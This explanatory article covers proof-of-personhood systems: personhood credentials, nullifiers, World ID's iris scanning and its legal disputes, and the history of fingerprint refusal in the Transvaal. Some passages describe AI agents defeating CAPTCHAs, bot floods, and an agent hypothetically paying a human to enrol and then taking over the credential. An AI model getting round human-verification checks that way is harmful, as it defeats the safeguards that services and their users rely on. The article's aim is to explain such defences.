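# Proof of personhood and the history of refusing identification

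## What proof of personhood is and what it means to refuse it

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an online account belongs to a human being whom the service has not already counted. It is narrower than identification. A bank checks a passport to find out which person is applying, whereas a forum running a personhood check needs to establish only that a new user is human and has not already signed up under another name.

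The idea developed among computer security researchers and cryptocurrency developers, who wanted to hold votes and distribute money online without keeping a register of names. It remained a specialist interest until AI programs could write, talk and browse well enough to pass for people. It is now spreading into ordinary services. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World, a project best known for scanning irises, had launched personhood checks for banking.

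Some people will not take part. People refused fingerprints, photographs, and identity numbers and cards long before the internet existed, and many of their reasons also apply to the new systems. But not taking part covers many situations, and telling them apart requires some idea of what the check involves.

### Why services count people

Many online services need to limit each person to one vote in a poll, one free trial or one place in a ticket queue. These limits fail when one actor can pose as many people. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, which *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) defines as the abuse of a digital network through the creation of many illegitimate personas. Punishments fail for the same reason, since banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another a minute later.

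Such attacks are older than today's AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, which obliged internet providers to treat all traffic alike. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), the paper that much of the current debate grew out of, reports that bots sent in nearly 18 million comments. Until recently, though, most schemes stayed small or crude because people had to be paid to write the posts and run the accounts. *Personhood credentials* argues that two trends are removing this limit. AI systems are becoming harder to tell from people, in what they write, in how they look and sound on a call, and in how they move around a website. They are also becoming cheaper and easier to get. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts the marginal cost of copying software at near zero, so an operator who has one convincing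 agent can add a thousand more for little money.

Raw traffic figures are a poor measure of how far this has gone. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) attributes 57.4% of HTML traffic, roughly the traffic in web pages, to bots, but that count includes search-engine crawlers and other programs that site owners welcome. The failure of Digg, a site where users share links and vote them up or down, is better evidence. Its new owners reopened it to the public on January 14, 2026, and closed it on March 14, blaming AI agents and automated accounts, as TechSpot reported. According to the company's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors, but this was not enough. A site that ranks stories by votes is of little use if nobody trusts the votes. This explanation comes from the company itself, however.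 Its chief executive also conceded, in remarks that Daily Dot reproduced, that Digg had not found a product people wanted, so bots may have brought down a business that was already struggling.

Older defences against bots are becoming less effective. The best known is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *HLL* (2026) tested AI agents on ten families of interactive puzzles and found that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, did well but not perfectly, while most agents were still unreliable. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.4% on pages with added distractions, with a perfect score on text puzzles and about 22% on its worst family. Newer models have since been released. An attacker who can keep retrying doesn't need a perfect score, and can even do without AI by paying people a fraction of a cent for each CAPTCHA they solve.

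Adler and colleagues find each of the other options inadequate. Fees fall hardest on poor users and barely slow profitable fraud. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to collect in bulk. A selfie with a driving licence reveals far more than the service needs, and AI can fake it anyway. Tools that detect AI-written text miss networks of fake accounts that only repost what real people wrote.

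### The 2024 proposal

Their alternative is the personhood credential, a digital credential that proves its holder is human and reveals nothing else. An issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity, checks each person and gives them at most one credential. The paper acknowledges that cryptographers first proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s. It adds a definition that does not depend on any particular technology, and argues that AI has made the matter urgent.

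The definition has two requirements. The first is a credential limit, which means that the issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer checks for duplicates at enrolment, and it either makes credentials expire or periodically checks that the original holder still has them, so that a stolen or sold one does not work forever. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity, which means that the holder appears to each service under a separate pseudonym, and neither the issuer nor the services can connect those pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

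The words "from a given issuer" matter for anyone who might refuse. Adler and colleagues considered having a single issuer and one credential per person, which would be the strongest defence against fake accounts. They rejected this because people who objected to that issuer's method would have to accept it or go without a credential, and they prefer several issuers, each with its own limit. With five issuers, a determined person could hold five credentials and open five accounts at a service that accepted them all, but not thousands. Each extra issuer gives objectors another option but also lets cheats get another credential, and the paper offers no formula for how many issuers there should be.

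The scheme assumes that AI cannot pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

In late 2026 the first of these still holds literally, since AI models remain largely unable to act in the physical world, as Semafor noted in a report on agents that pay people to act for them. Hiring people is a way around this limit. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people through a software interface. Semafor counted more than 11,000 job advertisements there, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An early measurement of the site found automated hiring and some abuse, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from it until others have repeated it on more platforms. An agent that cannot walk into an enrolment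 office could, in principle, pay someone who can and then take over the credential. The credential limit does not prevent this, but it makes the attack expensive, because a thousand fake accounts would take roughly a thousand willing accomplices.

The assumption also applies only to systems with a real offline step. Adler and colleagues allow an issuer to rely on a passport, reasoning that its holder must once have appeared in person to get it. That works if the issuer reads the signed chip in the passport. But if the issuer accepts a photograph of the passport over the internet, AI can fake the photograph, just as it can fake selfie checks.

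The claim about cryptography was that, as of August 2024, no human or machine knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers. Whether that remains true has to be judged separately for each cryptographic scheme. It would be a mistake in late 2026 to treat the claim as a lasting limit on AI, since a system that is good at mathematics can search for an efficient method. An issuer therefore needs schemes that it can replace. After replacing a broken scheme, it can cancel forged credentials and start again, but it cannot recall the records that services have already stored, and pseudonyms that nobody could link when people created them might become linkable later.

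Adler and colleagues name four areas of risk, in what they call a preliminary outline:

- Equitable access: services that demand a credential may shut out people who cannot get one. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system built on such documents would start with a large hole in it.
- Free expression: people may speak less freely if they suspect that someone can trace the credential back to them, whether or not anyone can.
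- Checks on power: issuers may decide which services can use their credentials, and large services decide which issuers count.
- Robustness to attack and error: an issuer could mint false credentials for its own ends, a dishonest service could trick users into uploading identity papers, and an ordinary person could simply lose a phone.

Two of the paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI, one of them while also a Harvard researcher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World's iris-scanning system. The authors disclose these ties and say that they endorse no particular system, but this is unlikely to reassure readers who are inclined to distrust proof of personhood.

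### One sign-up, step by step

Suppose a woman called Ines wants to join a neighbourhood forum that allows one account per person. The steps below follow Adler and colleagues' sketch, with the forum and a tax number as examples.

1. Ines enrols with an issuer. The issuer satisfies itself that she is a real person and runs a uniqueness check, which means comparing her with everyone already enrolled. If it works from tax numbers, it looks up whether anyone has already enrolled with hers.
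2. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the phone. The issuer lets her add the public key to its list of valid keys. It marks her tax number as used, but it does not need to record which key on the list is hers.
3. The forum asks for evidence that she is a person. Her phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. Here the statement is "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the issuer's list". The forum can verify this without learning which key.
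4. The phone also sends a nullifier, a number that it derives from her credential for this one service. If *k* is her private key and *s* is the forum's name, the nullifier is *N* = *F*(*k*, *s*), where *F* is a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. The forum stores *N* next to her new account.
5. A week later Ines tries to open a second account under a different name. Her phone has the same *k* and the forum has the same *s*, so the result is the same *N*. The forum finds it on file and turns the sign-up down.

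If Ines then joins a dating site, her phone uses that site's name in the calculation instead of the forum's, and produces a number with no visible relation to the first. The two operators could compare their whole databases and find no match. The zero-knowledge proof must also cover the nullifier, by showing that the key on the issuer's list is the one that produced *N*. Otherwise Ines could send a random number each time and pass as a new person. A service can allow each person three accounts, for example by letting the phone add a counter from one to three to the calculation.

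The protection hides the link between pseudonyms, but websites can still follow Ines through her browser, as they do today. If the issuer records when it issued each credential, the timing alone may be enough to identify her. If she loses her phone, an issuer that kept no link between her and her key cannot tell which key to cancel. To deal with lost phones, the issuer must keep some information about her, rely on something like a back-up code, or let all credentials expire quickly and make everyone renew.

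Cryptography does most of the work in steps three to five and very little in step one. No proof can establish that Ines has enrolled only once. For that the issuer needs some fact about the world that is hard to duplicate, often called a root of trust, and designers have tried four:

- The body: the issuer measures an iris, a palm or a fingerprint and compares it with the measurements of everyone enrolled before.
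- A state document: the issuer relies on a government having given each person only one passport or tax number.
- Social ties: people already in the system vouch for the newcomer, and software searches the pattern of vouching for signs of duplicates.
- Simultaneous presence: everyone gathers at the same time and collects one token each, since nobody can be in two places at once.

Designers disagree about which of these methods to build on. Adler and colleagues treat bodies, documents and social ties as the main methods, report that they disagree among themselves about the merits, and mention gatherings only as a way to start a network of vouching. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, firmly favors gatherings, which he calls pseudonym parties. He argues that online voting rights should depend only on being a person, and that each of the other methods fails on at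 least one of inclusion, equality, security and privacy. By his standard, a person who has lost every document, every device and even their memory should still be able to start again.

The choice of root largely determines who is left out. Some people object to a body scan for reasons that don't apply to a tax number, while people whom no state has registered can't use a tax number.

### Refusing, being unable and putting it off

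In a hypothetical town, the public library has begun to require a personhood credential for its online booking system, and three residents do not have one.

Gideon is a lay preacher who believes that no authority may record his body in a register. He owns a phone and lives ten minutes from the enrolment office. He knows he will lose his evening bookings if he doesn't enrol, but he stays away. This is principled refusal, which means declining on grounds of conscience, faith, dignity or politics, even when the person loses something by it.

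Nasrin came to the country as a refugee and wants to enrol, but the issuer accepts only passports and she has none. Her case is one of inability, as are those of people who lack a suitable phone, live too far from an enrolment site, or have fingerprints too worn for the scanner to read.

Colm has a passport and a phone, and he has no opinion on proof of personhood. He borrows two books a year and has not got round to proving his personhood, which is deferral rather than refusal.

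A survey or a company report would group them together as the adoption gap, the share of intended users who do not hold the credential. Two towns of a hundred people, again invented, each have 80 enrolled and therefore the same adoption gap. In the first, the 20 people not enrolled are 18 Colms, one Nasrin and one Gideon. In the second, they are two Colms, ten Nasrins and eight Gideons. If each town hall makes the credential compulsory for paying rent, and only the Colms enrol in response, enrolment rises to 98 in the first town and the policy looks like a success. In the second it rises to 82, and 18 people have trouble keeping their homes. Exclusion harm is what a person loses when a service closes to those without the credential, and adoption figures do not measure it.

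The remedies differ as well. Nasrin needs the issuer to accept other evidence. Colm needs a reason to bother, or just more time. More enrolment offices would not help Gideon, who needs either an accommodation (an exception for people who object to the standard procedure) or an alternative route (another way to book that anyone can use without explaining why).

Real people are harder to sort because they may misstate their reasons. Colm may tell a pollster that he is worried about privacy because it sounds better than laziness. Nasrin may say that she doesn't want a credential because she is tired of explaining that she can't get one. What people do when an obstacle disappears, or when the consequences of staying out get worse, is usually better evidence than what they say. But their behaviour can make them look more willing than they are. If Gideon had to choose between the scan and his job,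 he might well enrol, and the statistics would count him as a willing user. Where enrolment is compulsory and the penalties are heavy, high adoption is almost no guide to how many people object.

Adler and colleagues mention all three groups but don't separate them this way. They worry about refugees and others without papers, and about users who neglect the credential because it is a nuisance. They also foresee that if people choose not to verify themselves, others may discount what they write or label it disinformation. Their main safeguard is to make the credential an optional addition to a service that everyone can still use.

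Even if proof of personhood is optional, declining it may not stay neutral. In discussing AI agents, the paper draws on a result from the economics of disclosure. When honest parties can easily prove that they are honest, they will, and observers then start to treat silence as a bad sign. The paper applies this to agents whose owners decline to vouch for them, but it applies equally to people. Once most accounts on a forum carry a mark of personhood, readers will suspect the ones without it. That inference is sound only if every honest person can easily prove personhood, and Gideon and Nasrin can't. As more people like Colm enrol, the two of them will face more suspicion.

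Companies already expect some resistance. In March 2026 the discussion site Reddit announced that it would ask accounts showing signs of automation to "verify humanness" and might restrict those that failed, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. It planned to start with passkeys and Face ID, which are built into people's devices. These checks can show that somebody is holding the phone, but they do not stop one person with several phones from appearing as several people, so they meet only half of what proof of personhood requires. The chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that Reddit would confirm there was a person behind the account and "not who that person is", according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). His co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed that something had to change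 but said he did not know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors", in a post that appears in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*.

### The grounds people give

People who refuse on principle tend to have the same few reasons, often more than one. These are worth separating because a design that addresses one reason can fail to address another.

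Some people refuse because they believe their scripture or religious community forbids them to accept a number, be photographed or be scanned. Others find enrolment degrading. They may object to giving fingerprints because the police take them from suspects, or because the authorities demand them from only one group. Both groups object to enrolment itself, so promising to delete the data afterwards does not address their objection. Neither do zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers, which protect people when they use a credential, after they have enrolled. A different root of trust might help, and so might an issuer with the same requirements for everyone.

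A person can trust an issuer today and still fear misuse by whoever runs it in twenty years. Adler and colleagues grant that an issuer may become less trustworthy as its staff change, and that a hostile government could keep dissidents from getting credentials. Cryptography helps because an issuer cannot hand over records it never kept. But a system that scans bodies has to keep something to compare newcomers against, so cryptography does less to relieve this fear when the root of trust is biometric.

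People who object to compulsion may not object to the technology, and might happily use a credential if it were optional. They refuse because it is required, or because they expect a voluntary scheme to become compulsory. More privacy does not address their objection, but a working alternative does for as long as it remains available.

The last ground for refusal is distrust of a particular issuer, such as a company or a ministry. In principle this is the easiest objection to meet, because the objector can go to another issuer, if one exists and services accept it. One practical reason for the distrust is that outsiders find it hard to verify that a company's own scanning device has no back door. Another is that some existing systems come with a cryptocurrency token, which gives the issuer a financial interest unrelated to counting people. Hardly anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof for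 themselves, so most users have to take somebody's word that it works, and better mathematics will not change that. Adler and colleagues list among their open questions how people without expertise in cryptography could confirm that an issuer is keeping its privacy promises.

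## World ID: an iris scan to prove one is human

World operates the largest system built to prove personhood, and its credential is called World ID. The system has several features that people object to: it scans the body, relies on a scanner that its own developers make, and has paid users in its own cryptocurrency. It launched as Worldcoin on July 24, 2023. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, develops the technology, and a foundation in the Cayman Islands is legally responsible for the data.

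### From an eye to a credential

BayLDA (2025), Bavaria's data protection authority for private companies, reconstructed the enrolment procedure from World's documents and an inspection of its German offices. A newcomer installs World's phone app, confirms that they are at least 18 and consents to the use of biometric data. The app creates a private key and a matching public key. The newcomer then visits an Orb, a sphere with a high-resolution camera that also picks up infrared light. The Orb's software checks that a live person is standing there and is not wearing a contact lens with a false pattern. If so, the Orb photographs both irises, the coloured rings around the pupils.

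The Orb turns these pictures into an iris code, a string of zeros and ones. According to World's older white paper, which WorldDAO's *Biometrics* reproduces, the software passes small filters over the picture that respond to texture of a particular fineness and direction. Each response has a strength and a phase, which depends on where the light and dark bands fall. The software discards the strength, because lighting and camera settings affect it, and records only which of four ranges the phase lies in. The code is made up of these records, written as bits and strung together.

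Two photographs of one eye rarely give exactly the same code, so the system measures the Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. Identical codes have a distance of 0, and two random ones a distance of about 0.5. In the white paper's demonstration, noise heavy enough to hide the iris texture changed fewer than 20% of the bits. A designer can therefore pick a threshold in between and treat any closer pair as the same eye. If a newcomer's code matches no earlier one, World adds their public key to its list of valid keys on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain.

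Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes its own copies. In the early days users could also let World store the images, which could spare them another visit to an Orb, as The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* explained. The code, however, has to be kept in some form for comparison with later newcomers. So even if the Orb deletes its pictures, a person who objects to leaving any trace of their body in a database still has reason to stay away.

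BayLDA also noticed that World received a person's IP address whenever they used their World ID. A zero-knowledge proof hides which key produced it, but an IP address can point to a particular household.

### Splitting the codes

Until May 2024 World kept the iris codes as plain text in one database, and BayLDA found that this broke European rules on data security. World replied that the authority had imagined an unrealistic theft and that its encryption and access controls went beyond industry standards. By then it had already switched to secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers work out a result together without any of them seeing all the data. The system splits each stored code into two or more strings of random-looking numbers, called shares, and each participant keeps one.

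A toy example with four bits shows how two participants can compare codes that neither can read. Suppose the stored code is 0110 and the newcomer's is 0100, so they differ in one bit.

1. The first participant holds the random digits 7, 3, 8, 2. The second holds 3, 8, 3, 8. Each pair of digits adds up to a number that ends in the stored bit: 7 + 3 = 10 ends in 0, 3 + 8 = 11 ends in 1, and so on.
2. Both participants receive the newcomer's code. Each adds up its own digits, but subtracts wherever the newcomer has a 1. The first gets 7 − 3 + 8 + 2 = 14, and the second gets 3 − 8 + 3 + 8 = 6.
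3. They combine the results, 14 + 6 = 20, and add the number of 1s in the newcomer's code, which is one. The total is 21, and its last digit, 1, is the number of places in which the two codes differ.

Real codes are far longer and need larger numbers, but the principle is the same. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a paper on running such comparisons over big databases, notes that the Red Cross has a similar need, since it wants each person to collect aid only once.

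The version World introduced in May 2024 gave weaker protection than the example suggests. Both participants were companies inside the project, and both used Amazon's cloud service. Anyone who combined the two databases could have restored every code. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a security audit, covered a second version with three participants. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the computation later moved to the engineering firm Nethermind and to universities in Germany, South Korea and California, and neither the foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs any part of it. A thief would now have to break into several unrelated institutions. Users still have to trust those institutions, and any that replace them, not to combine their data.

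### How often the system turns away the wrong person

Comparing a newcomer with millions of people creates millions of chances for a mistake. Let *N* be the number of people enrolled and *f* the false-match rate, the probability that one comparison mistakes two different people for the same person. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* produce no false matches with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the system wrongly rejects the newcomer with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

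| False-match rate per comparison | Wrongful rejection with 18 million enrolled | Wrongful rejection with 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 in 10 million (one eye) | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0018% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 in 100 trillion (both eyes) | 0.00002% | 0.0012% |

The one-eye rate comes from John Daugman, whose method of computing iris codes is standard. World's white paper cites this rate and reports that the project's own software did about as well outside the laboratory. At that rate, a system that checked one eye would by now refuse about six honest newcomers in seven. The white paper therefore concludes that two people should count as the same only if both eyes match. The last row of the table multiplies the rates for the two eyes, which assumes that mistakes on one eye are independent of mistakes on the other. A fault that affects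 both pictures, such as poor focus, would make the true rate higher.

Requiring both eyes to match also helps cheats, because someone who comes back for a second World ID will get it if either eye fails to match its earlier code. With Daugman's figures, this would happen about once in 3,600 attempts. The white paper also lists an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that makes fewer false matches but misses 4.5% of true ones, which would let a cheat succeed about once in eleven attempts. A stricter threshold likewise rejects fewer honest newcomers but lets more repeat visitors through. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives the odds of a false match as 1 in 4 million at a threshold of 0.33 and 1 in 13 billion at the stricter 0.29.

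Daugman reported his rates himself, and NEC's come from tests by the American standards institute NIST. World made only the claim about its own software, when the project was much smaller. NIST now runs its tests with 500,000 people enrolled, about one thirty-sixth of World's total. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal at World's size. If the true rate were one in a billion, World would have wrongly rejected about 160,000 people as already enrolled while enrolling 18 million. India's Aadhaar scheme has had a different problem, in which a worn fingerprint may fail to match its owner's record.

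### Proofs without an Orb

World ID can check that someone is human without an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of check: a selfie, a government identity document and a visit to an Orb. Each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require. For someone who objects to iris scans but not to passports, the company's choice matters more than the cryptography.

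Zoom's check, which requires the Orb, went on general sale to Zoom's business customers on October 18, 2026. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), the software compares the face picture from the Orb, a fresh selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge beside the person. The badge lasts 24 hours, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. World promotes the product with the case of the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. The badge would help in a case like that, but it offers less protection among strangers, since a swindler with a World ID also gets one.

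In April 2026 World also upgraded the credential. Previously a World ID was a single key, so a person who lost the key lost the credential. Coinlive reports that version 4.0 replaces the single key with an entry in a public registry, to which the holder can attach keys for several devices. The holder can cancel a stolen key and may name a recovery agent, who helps them regain access if they lose all their keys. Nullifiers, the numbers that expose repeat use at one service, must then depend on the registry entry and not on any single key, because otherwise a person with three keys could pass as three people.

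### Lending a proof to an AI agent

A month earlier, World had released AgentKit, which lets World ID holders attach their proof of personhood to an AI agent so that it can show websites that a verified human is behind it. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reports that the test version was open to developers with a verified World ID.

Delegation changes what the credential proves. In the forum example, it showed that a person was signing up. When an agent presents it, it shows that some person has agreed to take responsibility for a program, which may be acting while that person sleeps. Sites can still enforce per-person limits if all of a holder's agents present the same nullifier. A ticket seller can then limit someone with a thousand agents to four tickets.

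Other companies have begun to build on this. Crowdfund Insider reports that Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, gives verified status to agents backed by a World ID, allowing them past anti-bot defences. According to ForkLog, the login company Okta plans a product that will let software developers check whether a real person is behind an agent and set rules accordingly. If websites start to block agents without such backing, people who refuse the Orb could lose the use of their agents as well as their own accounts.

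### Selling and renting

The iris comparison does not stop a person from enrolling once and then handing the credential to somebody else. BayLDA explained that World wants one ID per person because malicious actors might register many times or obtain IDs from others. Paying people to enrol increases the risk of such transfers, because someone who came for the money and has no use for a World ID loses little by selling it.

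World's main defence is Face Auth, which it began testing in September 2024. The app compares a selfie with the picture the Orb took, which is stored on the phone, so a buyer with a different face should fail. Face Auth protects only the services that request it. A seller can also still rent out a World ID by keeping the phone and taking a selfie whenever the customer needs one.

With the 2026 upgrade, a buyer can no longer be sure of keeping a World ID, since the seller may be able to cancel the buyer's key or recover the account. But the upgrade also makes lending easier in principle, because a holder can now add a customer's key without giving up their own. The main obstacle to mass fraud is therefore still the cost of accomplices, whom a fraudster may have to keep paying.

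### Eighteen million out of a billion

After the 2023 launch, Tools for Humanity planned to verify a billion people. By April 2026 it had verified nearly 18 million with the Orb, less than 2% of that goal, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which cites Business Insider. At the average pace since the launch, verifying the rest would take about 150 years. The company, which had more than 500 employees, began cutting jobs in June.

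The company is now trying to reach people through services they already use. In April it announced arrangements with the dating app Tinder, where users who have visited an Orb can get a mark on their profile, and with Zoom and Docusign, an electronic signature service. In October it presented a set of tools for banks, but Torpey notes that it named no bank as a customer. Torpey lists Pantera Capital and Bain Capital among the early partners for the Zoom product, but neither is wholly independent of the company, because Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had both bought World's token.

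### Is paid consent free?

World gave its tokens to people who enrolled, which led to a court case in Kenya. The tokens were worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $50), according to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026). In August 2023 thousands of people queued at a conference centre in Nairobi, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans iris data after High Court ruling* (2026), and the authorities suspended the project that year.

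Five Kenyan organisations sued, and on May 5, 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* that the project had broken the law. The project had started collecting data before registering, had not properly assessed the risks to privacy, and had sent data abroad without showing that it would be safe there. The judge also held that people had not consented freely. She wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans" and reasoned that tokens could be an irresistible incentive, especially for vulnerable people who knew little about their rights.

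One can object that payment alone does not make a choice unfree. People take unpleasant jobs for money, and a ban on payment takes $50 away from somebody who may have understood the bargain. The Kenyan judgment does not settle this, because the judge found other faults with the consent besides payment. Disclosures were vague, and some Orb operators had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. Such consent would be invalid even if nobody had received a token. The stronger argument against payment is that people are paid once but can never replace an iris if its code leaks.

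The judge ordered World to delete the Kenyan data within seven days. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed the deletion more than eight months later, in a notice dated January 20, 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The ruling forbids World to collect iris scans without a proper assessment or by buying consent with tokens, so a registered version that does not pay people for scans could in principle return.

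Regulators elsewhere have also objected to the payment. The Philippine privacy commission ordered World to stop in October 2025, and Torpey quotes its finding that the tokens amounted to "undue influence". Brazil's data protection authority forbade World to pay for scans in January 2025, saying payment could interfere with free consent. In November 2025, Thailand's regulator ordered the project to stop exchanging tokens for scans and to delete 1.2 million scans.

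Other authorities have acted on different grounds. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop because it considered the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive", an objection that would apply even if nobody were paid. Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025 over the registration of its local operators. Colombia ordered it to close in October 2025 for breaches of data protection law.

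### The right to leave

The German case is about what happens to iris codes after enrolment. World asked new users for consent to scan their irises and compare them with everyone else's. It then kept their codes to check later users against, relying on what European law calls a legitimate interest, which does not require consent. Users therefore could not withdraw, and the app's deletion screen listed the iris code as something they could not delete.

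World defended this by arguing that the codes are not personal data, because it holds no names to go with them, and that splitting them removes any doubt. It also stressed that enrolment is voluntary. Its most serious argument was that a right to deletion would defeat the system's purpose, because someone banned from a service could erase their code, enrol again and return as a new person.

BayLDA rejected these arguments. It reasoned that a code whose whole purpose is to tell one person from everyone else is personal data even without a name, and that the shares are too because someone could recombine them. It told World to delete the European codes and shares collected up to December 13, 2024, to obtain explicit consent for keeping any in future, and to give users a way to erase them.

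World is right that letting people erase their codes would weaken bans, but this does not show that the system would collapse. If erasing a code also cancelled the World ID that came with it, people could leave and return, but nobody could hold two valid credentials at once, so an attacker still could not build up a thousand accounts. Services would lose the ability to ban somebody for life, which is a real loss but a smaller one than the collapse of the system. World itself let users undo their verification for about five weeks in the spring of 2024, and withdrew the option when it began splitting the codes.

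BayLDA (2024) announced the decision on December 19, 2024, and World appealed, as BeInCrypto reported. The order's deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, so the appeal affects when they begin. The order also covers people in Spain, according to *Iris-scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data* (Escudé Macià, 2024). Spain's regulator, the AEPD, had blocked the project in March 2024 after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw consent. World later committed to stopping its activity there, according to the title of the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*.

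### Who has refused

These are all decisions by states, and they reveal little about how many individuals have refused. When BayLDA opened its full investigation in July 2023, it had received no complaints from anyone in Europe. This is weak evidence that people were content, since the project had only just launched. Complaints are also a poor way to find people who refused, because a person who never enrols has no data to complain about. Under Kenyan law, only people whose data a company holds may complain to the regulator, which is why the five organisations had to go to court.

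Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US government, accused the project of "cataloguing eyeballs" and wrote that "the human body is not a ticket-punch", as The Conversation reported. He objects to using the body as a pass at all, so splitting the iris codes and deleting the photographs would not resolve his objection. We can't tell from one well-known critic how common this view is.

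The adoption figures don't help much either. InternetUA's report suggests that reluctance to hand over biometric data may be one reason for the slow growth, but it also mentions that people have to travel to a verification site. Most of the 982 million people World still needs to reach its target have probably never been near an Orb or had a reason to look for one. The queues in Nairobi are just as hard to interpret, because they show that thousands of people would accept a scan for about $50, but not how many of them would have done so for nothing.

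Offices may soon provide better evidence. World offers to install Orbs at firms that buy the Zoom product, so that employees can enrol at work. Those employees will know what the scan is for, have an Orb nearby and have to decide in view of their employer. Anyone who declines will appear on calls without a badge that their colleagues have.

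## Fingerprint registration in the Transvaal, 1906 to 1914

Resistance to registration in the Transvaal, a British colony that is now part of South Africa, came from the people the government wanted to register, whereas most of the recorded resistance to World has come from regulators. In 1907 nearly all of the colony's Indian residents refused to register, despite the risk of prison and deportation. A few months later nearly all of them registered, most with fingerprints.

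Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer in his thirties, led the campaign against registration. *Gandhi's Progressive Disillusionment* (Breckenridge, 2011), a historical study based on archival records, shows that he promoted fingerprinting before he fought it, and promoted it again in the middle of the fight. Popular accounts treat the campaign as a revolt against fingerprinting.

### The thumbprints Indians had accepted

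Britain took the Transvaal from the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent, in a war that ended in 1902. In June 1903 Gandhi met Lord Milner, who governed the colony, and complained, among other things, that Indians had to supply three photographs for a pass to leave and return, which implied that "all Indians were criminally inclined". Yet in the talks that followed, the Indian representatives agreed to new registration certificates that carried a thumbprint. Gandhi later said they did this voluntarily, "to please Lord Milner".

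In 1904 Gandhi urged the neighbouring colony of Natal to require thumbprints on promissory notes (written promises to repay a debt) made by Indians who could not sign their names in English. An impostor could mark a note with a cross in front of a magistrate and leave somebody else with the debt, but Gandhi believed nobody could forge a thumbprint. Natal revised its law to include his suggestion.

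Gandhi saw nothing wrong with this special rule for Indians, but he objected in March 1906, when a border official demanded a thumbprint from a Mr Johari, who represented a Natal trading firm and had travelled in Europe and America. Gandhi asked whether officials meant to treat the man as a criminal for "wearing a brown skin". Breckenridge suggests that until then Gandhi had not imagined officials would ask well-known merchants for thumbprints. Gandhi thought a thumbprint protected a labourer who could not write but insulted a man whom everyone could recognise.

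### What changed in 1906

Lionel Curtis, the official who designed the new registration system, wanted to "shut the gate against the influx of an Asiatic population". In March 1906 he told Indian leaders that it would be convenient to have all ten fingerprints on the permit, and they flatly refused. According to *Fingers and thumbs* (Breckenridge, 2008), the department that controlled Chinese labourers in the Transvaal already ran a fingerprint registry, and its staff advised Curtis on building another for Indians.

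The government published its draft law on August 22, 1906. Indians and Chinese would have to register again, carry a registration certificate and show it to any policeman who asked. Those who failed to register could lose the right to live in the colony. The draft applied to women, and to children aged eight and over. It left the method of identification to later regulations and did not mention fingerprints.

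In December 1907, Gandhi used a police manual to explain to his readers why the number of fingers mattered. One thumbprint lets an official check that the man holding a certificate is the man who received it. Ten prints also let a clerk find the record of a man who gives a false name, because the clerk can file the records by the patterns on the fingers. If the clerk sorts patterns into only two kinds, one thumb divides the register into two groups, and ten fingers divide it into 2^10 = 1,024. A search through 10,000 people then comes down to about ten records, if the patterns are evenly spread. A uniqueness check needs the same ability to search everyone by their bodies. The police took ten prints from criminals because criminals lie about their names, but Gandhi argued that the government had no need to search for Indians this way. An Indian trader "wants himself to be identified", he wrote,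 because he could not live in the colony unless his name was on the records.

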